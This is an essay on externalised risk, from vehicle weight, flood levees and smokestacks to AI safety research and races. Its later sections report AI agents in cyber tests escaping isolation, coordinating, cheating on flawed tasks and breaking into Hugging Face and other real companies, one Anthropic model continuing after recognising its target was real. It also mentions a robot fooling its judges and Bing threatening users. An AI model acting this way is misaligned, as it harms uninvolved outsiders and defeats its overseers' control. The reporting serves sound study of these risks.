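A driver who takes reasonable care usually isn't liable for a crash, however heavy the vehicle. Courts hold drivers of large pickups and small cars to the same standard of care, although a pickup is likely to do more damage. Traffic fines don't depend on vehicle weight either. In states with "no-fault" rules, accident victims largely bear their own costs or claim from their own insurers, so drivers of light cars pay for the worse injuries they suffer.

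Liability insurance could correct this if owners of more dangerous vehicles paid higher premiums. But when White wrote in 2002, most states required little coverage. The most common minimum was $25,000 for one person's injuries, far less than the cost of a death, and insurers had little reason to charge for damage above that limit. One insurer charged the same for every type of vehicle, and another charged owners of pickups and SUVs in Missouri less than owners of cars. These practices may have changed since.

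White suggests higher compulsory insurance, lower speed limits for heavy vehicles and a return to fault-based liability in no-fault states. The last change would help only if the driver of the heavier vehicle was at fault, so by her argument a careful pickup driver would still pay nothing for the extra danger to others.

In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil explains why negligence law does little to influence which vehicles people choose. In theory, people who choose more dangerous vehicles must take more care under the Hand test. But courts expect much the same precautions, such as staying sober and checking mirrors, from the driver of a small car and the driver of an SUV.

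Even a court that applied the test perfectly might not solve the problem. In one of Weil's examples, the first few precautions reduce risk a lot and later ones progressively less. For an activity that could cause an injury of about $1,293, the test would require $300 of precautions and leave others with an expected loss of $646. For one that could cause an injury of about $4,946, it would require $800 of precautions and leave them with an expected loss of $1,649. Choosing the more dangerous activity would therefore cost the injurer $500 more in precautions and other people about $1,000 more in expected losses. The result depends on how quickly precautions reduce risk. In another of Weil's examples, each extra $100 removes 1% of the remaining risk, and the expected loss to others is the same for both kinds of activity.

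Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. This would give drivers a reason to choose a less dangerous vehicle. It would also make a company liable if it tested an AI model carefully but still damaged an outsider's computers.

The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner reply that strict liability can encourage victims to take part in risky activities too often, because someone else pays for their injuries. Weil accepts that victims' behaviour matters, and would compare how much each side contributed to the risk when neither was negligent. This seems fairer to a pedestrian than to someone who rides a motorcycle for fun, but courts would find it hard to apply.

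Strict liability also makes Perry's problem worse. If the bus driver had to pay for every pedestrian he injured, he would slow down to save $500 at a cost of $50, and no court could excuse him because of the patients. So strict liability works best when the main danger comes from the activity itself, as with a heavy pickup, and less well when the precautions would harm other people.

### Flood law

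For a long time, many American courts treated floodwater as a "common enemy" that landowners could keep out even if they pushed it onto their neighbours. In 1916 the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Cubbins* to reject the claim of a landowner who said that levees along the Mississippi had worsened flooding on his land. The rule let landowners shift risk onto others without their consent and without compensating them, and it didn't require the protection to prevent more harm than it caused.

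Many states have since adopted a "reasonable use" rule for surface water, under which a landowner's interference with the flow must be reasonable given its benefits and the harm to others. Missouri's highest court abandoned the common-enemy rule in 1993, in a case about land that flooded after the state built a highway bypass.

A balancing test could give the same answer as a cost-benefit analysis, but some courts have also considered who should bear the cost. In *Armstrong* (1956), a developer piped rainwater from a new housing estate into a stream, which then eroded land downstream. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the houses were socially useful but saw no reason why neighbours should always bear the cost instead of the developer. A builder can therefore have to pay for the damage a project causes even when the project is worth building.

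Lawsuits come after the damage, and it is hard to prove how much of a flood came from a particular levee. Federal rules are meant to prevent the harm. Communities in the National Flood Insurance Program must keep a strip along mapped rivers, called the floodway, open for the 100-year flood. They normally can't allow new construction there unless an engineer shows that it won't raise the water level of that flood at all. To get an exception, a community has to notify the owners whose land would be affected and certify that no buildings stand where the water would rise.

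This rule comes close to the rights-based answer, since it protects homes even when a project would bring a large net gain. But it is less strict than it sounds, because planners usually draw the floodway so that building on the rest of the floodplain can raise flood levels by up to a foot, and the people affected don't have to agree.

Under the EU's Floods Directive of 2007, a country's flood plan may not include measures that significantly increase flood risk in other countries in the same river basin, upstream or downstream, unless the countries concerned have coordinated the measures and agreed on a solution. This gives the Netherlands some protection from the effects of German flood defences, but it doesn't cover risk that one German town shifts to another.

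It is hard to tell how much flooding these rules have prevented, because nobody can observe the levees that people would have built without them. The evidence that poor enforcement weakens the rules is clearer, since many levees along the upper Mississippi are higher than the US Army Corps of Engineers authorised.

### Vehicle rules that protect people outside

European regulators have restricted some vehicle features that endanger other people. A bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle, can protect its lights and radiator but hits a pedestrian much harder than a bumper that gives way. A 2005 EU directive required new bull bars for cars and light vans to pass tests with dummy legs or heads. This in effect ended the sale of rigid bars for those vehicles, though the directive didn't remove bars already on the road.

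The EU applies similar tests to the fronts of the vehicles themselves. Laboratories fire dummy heads at the hood and dummy legs at the bumper to measure the force a pedestrian would experience. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers, also includes pedestrian tests in its scores.

Crash data from Sweden and Germany suggest that pedestrians hit by cars that score well in Euro NCAP's tests suffer less severe injuries. This is some of the better evidence that such tests help, but it is a correlation. Cars with high scores are often newer and may have better brakes, so they may hit pedestrians at lower speeds.

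The United States has moved more slowly. In September 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed its first safety standard to protect the heads of pedestrians who hit the hood of a car, SUV or pickup. It estimated that the standard would save 67 lives a year, far fewer than the 509 that Tyndall estimated a limit on front-end height would save. One reason for the difference is that a softer hood doesn't help someone whom a high front pushes under the vehicle. The proposal would bind manufacturers only after the agency issued a final rule.

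European protection for pedestrians could also weaken. In August 2025, the EU and the United States announced that they intended to accept each other's car standards. Depending on how they do so, manufacturers might be able to sell American pickups in Europe without passing the European pedestrian tests.

Under a charge based on weight, buyers can still choose a heavier vehicle, but they pay more for it. Washington, D.C. introduced a registration fee of $500 a year for cars and light trucks above 6,000 lb, which adds up to $7,500 over fifteen years. Li estimated that an average light truck imposes $2,444 in accident costs on others, which is well below the fee even after adjusting for inflation. But vehicles above 6,000 lb probably do more harm than the average light truck, so the fee isn't necessarily too high.

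Such a fee reflects danger only roughly, because someone who hardly drives pays as much as someone who drives every day. France taxes the sale of heavy cars, but when the tax began in 2022 it exempted electric ones, which can do as much damage in a collision as other cars of the same weight. Weight charges also don't compensate the people who get hurt, unless the government uses the money to do so.

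The strongest evidence for changing vehicles comes from a voluntary redesign that lined up the fronts of SUVs with those of cars and helped make SUVs much less dangerous to people in cars.

### Tall smokestacks

Weil uses an example from other legal scholars in which a factory can pay $120 to raise its smokestack. Its fumes do $110 of damage to nearby residents at low output and $130 at high output. Negligence law would require the taller stack only at high output, so the factory may produce less to avoid paying for it. The example assumes that a taller stack eliminates the harm, but in the United States, taller stacks moved much of it downwind.

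The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on the concentration of pollutants in the air people breathe. A power company could meet them near its plant by emitting less or by releasing the same smoke higher up. In a simple model of how smoke spreads, the highest concentration at ground level is proportional to:

Q / h²

Here Q is the amount a plant emits and h is the height at which the smoke levels off. Doubling the height cuts the peak concentration by three quarters without reducing emissions. This is a large improvement for people near the plant. But the sulphur dioxide stays in the air longer and can travel hundreds of kilometres, forming fine particles and acid rain on the way.

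The number of American smokestacks above 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985. Local regulators had little reason to object to them, because their own air became cleaner and the pollution often ended up in another state. Local governments have the same incentive when a levee floods the next county.

In 1977 Congress stopped regulators from counting any stack height beyond "good engineering practice" when they set a plant's emission limit. That is roughly the height needed to keep nearby buildings from dragging the smoke down to the ground, or 65 metres if that is higher. A company could still build a taller stack, but it had to control its emissions as if the extra height weren't there.

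The change removed much of the reason to build very tall stacks, but existing ones remained, and those from before 1971 kept their credit. Good engineering practice could also justify a very tall stack next to a large boiler house. At the end of 2010, federal auditors counted 284 stacks of at least 500 feet at American coal plants.

Sulphur dioxide emissions fell much more after Congress passed a law in 1990 that limited the total. Power companies needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could trade permits. A taller stack didn't reduce the number of permits they needed. Power plants' emissions fell by more than 90% between 1990 and 2020, although later regulations, cheap natural gas and the closure of coal plants caused part of that decline.

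## Whether AI safety research can raise the risk to others

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Much of it is work on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developer intends. But companies can sell a safer system more widely, and the methods that make it safer may also help them build a more powerful one. Researchers disagree about whether these side effects could leave other people worse off.

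### How alignment work could backfire

Supporters of alignment research have given one of the clearest statements of this worry. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), which advises governments and foundations that fund such research, describes four ways the research could make a large accident or serious misuse more likely.

Alignment research may raise the risk to others by advancing AI's abilities more than it improves the safeguards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is a common training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at ordinary tasks such as summarising text. Users will pay more for a better product, and the developer can spend the income on a more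 powerful successor.

Alignment research can also produce ideas that help people build AI. A team that found a way for models to handle longer texts credited earlier research into the inner workings of neural networks, a field that may also help detect deception by AI. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

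Alignment work may also create false confidence. A robot that was supposed to pick up objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it. A company or regulator could likewise be fooled by an AI system that only appears aligned. A method that works only on current systems can also mislead people. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was visibly misaligned and threatened some users, and Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to improve it. Guest and colleagues suggest that this failure may have done some good, because it caused little harm and drew attention to a problem that RLHF might not solve in more capable systems.

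Alignment also makes AI more useful to whoever controls it, including people with bad aims. A government that wants to watch its whole population would benefit from a system that reliably follows its orders. A system that serves its users too faithfully can cause similar problems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as a radical opponent of AI, the earlier version, which OpenAI apparently did not mean to release, suggested assassinating named leaders in the field.

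Finally, research could make a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley".

### Just safe enough to release

Suppose a company would gain 10 from releasing an AI system. An accident would cost 200, of which the company would bear 20 and other people 180. If p is the probability of an accident, the company expects to gain 10 − 20p, so it releases the system once p falls below 50%. The expected gain to society as a whole is 10 − 200p, which is positive only if p is below 5%.

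| Chance of an accident | Released? | Company | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Yes | +2 | −72 | −70 |
| 20% | Yes | +6 | −36 | −30 |
| 5% | Yes | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| 2% | Yes | +9.6 | −3.6 | +6 |

If the chance of an accident is 60%, the company keeps the system to itself and nobody gets hurt. If safety research cuts that chance to 40%, the company releases the system and other people's expected loss is 72, so they are worse off even though the system is safer. After that, more research helps them, and a cut from 40% to 20% halves their expected loss. An improvement does the most harm if it stops just below 50%.

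This is risk compensation, but a company's response can be much larger than a driver's. The company can go from not releasing a system to selling it worldwide, so a small gain in safety can have a large effect. The company also has to estimate p. If it believes p is 40% when it is really 60%, it will release a system that is too dangerous even by its own standard.

When p is below 5%, society gains overall, but other people bear a risk and get nothing in return, like the residents of the street where the workshop fan blew its fumes. In reality, other people would probably get some benefit, since customers benefit from AI too. If the release were worth 30 to them, society would gain at any p below 20%, and other people would be better off at any p below about 17%.

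The company's threshold is ten times society's because it bears only a tenth of the cost. If it had to pay the full 200, it would wait until p fell below 5%. But no company could pay for the worst accidents that AI researchers worry about, so liability can't bring the company's threshold all the way down to society's. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release that posed more risk than society would accept. A regulator could still allow too much risk if it counted only the harm in its own country.

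### When safer systems are also more capable

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in a model's general abilities as a by-product of safety research. For example, a model might make fewer false statements if it were trained to admit when it is unsure or given more knowledge, but more knowledge would also make it better at many other tasks, including harmful ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider greater ability bad in itself. A more intelligent system can avoid some mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

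They propose that safety researchers report how much each new method improves safety and how much it changes general ability, such as accuracy in recognising images. Readers could then tell whether the method made a model safer than its ability alone would predict.

Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of accuracy usually comes with one extra point on a safety test. A method that adds 6 points to both improves safety only as much as one would expect from a more capable model, while a method that adds 5 points to the safety score and leaves accuracy unchanged improves safety by more than that. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that this second kind of progress is possible in anomaly detection, where a model has to notice unfamiliar inputs. More accurate image classifiers were generally better at this, but some methods improved detection with little change in accuracy.

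In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues applied a similar test to many safety benchmarks. They combined each language model's results on standard ability tests into one score and checked how closely the models' safety results followed it. Results on many benchmarks, including a widely used test of truthfulness, followed it closely. Results on tests of social bias and of resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards did not. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

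A better score on a safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence of progress in safety unless researchers also report the change in ability. Models trained with more computing power may do better on both kinds of test, so the correlation doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable. Developers have also changed their training methods since 2024, which could have strengthened or weakened the link.

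One objection to the proposal is that researchers need more capable systems to study some long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can leave building such systems to the many other people already doing it. This is a reasonable answer, but it also weakens their original worry, because if so many others are making AI more capable, an accidental contribution from safety research may not speed up progress much.

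### What competitors do with a safety gain

Developers in a race face a trade-off between safety and performance, because working more carefully weakens or delays their system. When research makes their technology safer, they can keep the full reduction in risk or give up some of it to get ahead.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that compete to be first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Both learn more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster, which lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is higher the more hostile the states are.

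In one example, e is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a 25% chance, both states wait, and they deploy the weaker version only if the second state catches up. In the model, the overall chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 4%. If safety research cuts the 25% to 15%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall chance rises to about 16%. Even if the research cut the 25% to 5%, the overall chance would be about 5%, slightly higher than before the research.

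These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that is stable in the model. If they were already deploying their most powerful versions, any safety gain would reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues think very hostile states are more likely to do this, because they have more to lose by waiting. Safety research is most likely to backfire when less hostile rivals are holding back because the technology is too dangerous. Researchers might then wait to share a small improvement until they had made more progress, or work on a weaker version so that states would choose it instead.

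Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Developers can use it for safety as well as performance, so one might expect it to help. In their model, a developer's safety is:

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here X is the computing power the developer uses for safety, p is the performance of its system, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A is a constant, α is how strongly safety responds to computing power, and β is how strongly performance does. The result, s, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance.

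Let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose a developer with an s of 9 quadruples the computing power it uses for each purpose, which doubles its system's performance. If θ is 1.5, the system becomes so much harder to make safe that the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90% to 86%, but if θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 93%. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical competitors, cheaper computing reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. They cite evidence that more computing power improves results on some safety tests, but there is too little research to say whether θ is above or below α/β for advanced AI.

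*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that are already racing and that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. Each company therefore bears only a third of the danger it adds by speeding up, and speeding up also improves its chance of becoming the market leader.

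A company in this race will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the danger added up over time, by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income. κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a company's odds of leading the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader as a prize. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives about 0.083. A rule that slowed all three companies equally wouldn't change which was likely to lead, so the industry as a whole would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025.

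In this model, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

Now suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of the safety gain here, and up to about a third for larger improvements in Gan's calculations. Outsiders still end up safer, unlike in the two-state example, because the companies were already racing and the safety gain didn't trigger a new release.

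The size of the effect is uncertain because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose several other values for illustration. The calculation is most useful for showing that developers can respond to a safety gain by taking more risk and still leave everyone safer than before.

### A race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The 338 online participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, and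 tied players split it.

Unsafe choices also carried a risk, because a player who won or tied could lose all the money earned in the task. The probability of this loss rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

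The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, although they had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was higher. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. If the lower maximum counts as a safety improvement, players showed no sign of responding to it by taking more risk. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, but after the first round the difference could have been due to chance.

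The other player's behaviour seemed to matter more. When the players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

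Stafford and colleagues similarly conclude that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one if the states are very hostile and the one behind still has a fair chance of winning with its current technology. The state that is behind may gamble on an unsafe system, but if it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely.

In the experiment, however, the risk fell only on the player who took it. People might be more careful when they could hurt others, or less careful because the harm would fall on someone else. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about competitive pressure but little about how a company would treat risks to the public.

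### Why there may be too little safety research

Supporters of more safety research agree with critics that developers bear only part of the harm they cause. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a public good, such as a stable climate, is available to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Companies may provide too little AI safety because they pay for it themselves while most of the benefit goes to other people, and because each can wait for someone else to do the work.

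Suppose a research project would cost 30 and reduce expected harm by 5 for each of five AI companies and by 75 for the public. Society would gain 70. But no company would spend 30 to save 5, and even if all five shared the cost, together they would save only 25. The neighbours whose protection also helped each other bought too little of it for the same reason. A public funder could pay for the project, and should reject it because of side effects only if it expected them to cause more than 70 in harm.

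Safety knowledge also differs from a heavy car or a tall levee because other people can copy it without making its first user less safe. If a careful company publishes a way to detect deception in its models, a careless rival can use it too, which may protect people the rival's system would otherwise have harmed. RLHF spread through the industry this way, though it made chatbots more useful as well as safer.

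Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance AI's abilities, which governments may not want rivals to have. This makes the measures harder to share. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards. They admit that this would often be a bad idea, because it would go against scientific openness and make it harder for others to check the work.

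Gan's model supports more openness. If all three companies immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In reality, companies would keep some research to themselves or publish it late, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish.

An unsafe technology can also do only limited lasting damage if its users bear the harm. If flying were too dangerous, people would stop flying. They accept the remaining risk because they think the journey is worth it. A technology is more likely to leave the world much worse off when its failures harm people who don't use it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. Even then, accidents usually hurt developers too, so they have some reason to make the technology safer over time.

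A chatbot that keeps giving paying customers wrong answers will lose them, so AI's everyday faults are less likely to do lasting damage. That commercial pressure offers less protection against failures that mainly hurt outsiders or do permanent damage before anyone can correct them. Competition can also make people accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that it could respond quickly to a Soviet attack. In 1968 one crashed in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and spread radioactive material over the ice. There was no nuclear explosion, but Danish territory bore much of the damage from a risk the United States had taken for its own defence.

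The dangerous valley is also limited to systems that a developer is holding back for safety reasons. Companies already sell powerful AI systems, and making one of these safer mostly reduces the risk to people who would have faced it anyway. The developer may respond by adding features or selling to more customers, but this would leave others worse off only if the added harm exceeded the whole safety gain.

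Guest and colleagues share this favourable view. They expect governments and foundations can manage the four problems well enough to make support for alignment research "highly beneficial". Their argument is mainly about which research to fund. Companies already have good reasons to pay for work that makes their products more useful, so public money should go first to work that mostly reduces risk, such as research on detecting unexpected behaviour.

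### Whether one careful developer should hold back

A developer that considers its system too dangerous can stop, but its rivals may carry on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

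The argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone loses customers and influence to less careful ones. Suppose its system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 200 units of harm, while a rival's system has a 30% chance. The expected harm from customers using the careful company's system is 20. If the company withdraws and they all switch to the rival, the expected harm rises to 60. If only a quarter switch and the rest do without, it falls to 15, assuming that harm is proportional to use. As with burglar alarms, the result depends on how much of the danger moves elsewhere. In this example, withdrawing reduces harm if fewer than a third of the customers switch.

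The main argument against the change is that every company can reason the same way, so none will stop. A company also has a financial interest in believing that its rivals are less careful than it is. A firm pledge by one company might encourage others to make the same pledge, or make it easier for a government to require one. A pledge that depends on having a lead offers less reassurance in a close race.

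Gan's model gives some support to holding back. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on more capable systems from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. But the company that slows down arrives about four years after its rivals. By the model's formula, its chance of leading the market falls from one in three to about one in 80, so few companies would slow down voluntarily.

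This result counts against the claim that restraint by one company achieves nothing. It doesn't address the worry about careless rivals, because Gan assumes that all three companies devote the same share of computing power to safety and are equally dangerous at the same speed. And if market leadership were less valuable, the rivals could speed up when one company slows down slightly.

Jensen and colleagues' model includes developers that differ in how careful they are. In it, subsidising a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its competitors usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy to any single developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can get far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. This gives some support to Anthropic's condition,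 since a company with a large lead can pause without losing the race. It gives less support to the idea that a slightly more careful company makes the world safer just by staying competitive.

A rule for all developers would avoid much of this dispute, but people would have to agree on what it should limit. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it to leave the incentive to race unchanged. The audits could still reduce risk if they led to more safety work. In Gan's model, if all three companies raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would race faster, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same amount of safety research and a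 common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

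## Who bears the risk of AI testing and safeguards

Before AI companies release a model, they test whether it could help someone do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computers. They usually switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse such work, to see what it can do without them. These tests protect the public if they lead to better precautions. But in 2026 several models got onto the internet during tests and broke into the computers of companies that weren't involved. Safeguards can affect outsiders too. For example, a developer that gives a powerful model only to selected companies leaves everyone else without it.

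### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it announced that AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack but didn't know who was behind it.

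The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and use weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards. The other did most of the damage. It was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

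Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in ExploitGym, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

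The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI to read most of the records, so they may have missed things. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The agents copied four private collections of Hugging Face's code and gained administrator control over part of its systems. Hugging Face had to rebuild computers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, but found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site. The agents also misused a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

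Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and decided that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down. They resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

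On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were connected to the attack and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day. It then shut down the research model and began to isolate risky tests more strongly. It also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but staff also have to act on an alarm, and in June they let the test continue.

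### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of those runs a model broke into a real organisation's systems, and that three organisations were affected. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

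- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
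- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July. It notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its findings, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

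Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the three incidents. He also wrote that Anthropic had not told him how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year, or whether these were the only cases.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before each test, testers should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access, and a monitor should stop any run that goes out of bounds.

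A sealed environment wouldn't have prevented every incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been, because the public cases are only the ones that somebody looked for or noticed. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

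### What the tests revealed

OpenAI calls the July incident the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. It showed that agents could cooperate to break into a well-defended company, and other companies now have time to prepare for such attacks. OpenAI also told the maker of the affected software about the flaws its agents had used. Anthropic learned that its checks before release had shown no sign of behaviour this bad, and it added a test in which the model can't complete the task without breaking the rules.

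This knowledge is valuable, but that doesn't mean the harm was necessary to gain it. Suppose a test prevents 100 units of harm to the public but creates 5 units of expected harm to outsiders, which the developer could eliminate by spending 2 on a better-sealed environment. The developer should spend the 2 because doing so would save other people 5, even though the test's external-to-internal ratio is already only 0.05. But a developer that doesn't have to pay for the harm to outsiders saves money by taking the risk.

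Anthropic has since shown that it can study this behaviour without endangering anyone. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it in simulations where another AI model made up the result of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated companies. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

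A simulation can't replace every realistic test, since a model may act differently if it detects the simulation. That gives AISI a reason to allow internet access in some tests. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had meant these models to reach the internet, so nobody had decided to accept the outsiders' losses for the sake of a more realistic test.

The term "third party" fits Hugging Face imperfectly, because cyber tests are supposed to make everyone safer, including Hugging Face. Its position resembles that of those homes behind the Sny Island levees that face more flood damage than they would without the levees. Hugging Face shares the benefit with everyone else, but it bore much of the burden alone.

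### Whether the victims were paid

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Instead of suing, he asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for people building security tools (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). The computing power would have helped the whole field, so the sum isn't an estimate of his company's losses. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

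OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This access may help Hugging Face resist future attacks, but it doesn't compensate the company for the last one. Anthropic says it is helping the organisations it reached to repair the damage. There is no public record of a payment by either developer, although they may have settled privately.

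A lawsuit against OpenAI might change how developers run their tests, but it isn't designed to compensate Hugging Face. On 29 September, a public interest law group sued the company in California and accused it of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access. The group says the incident diverted its own work and resources. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the suit without merit.

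A recent California law bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A victim may still have to prove both that the developer was careless and how large the loss was.

### Giving some defenders a head start

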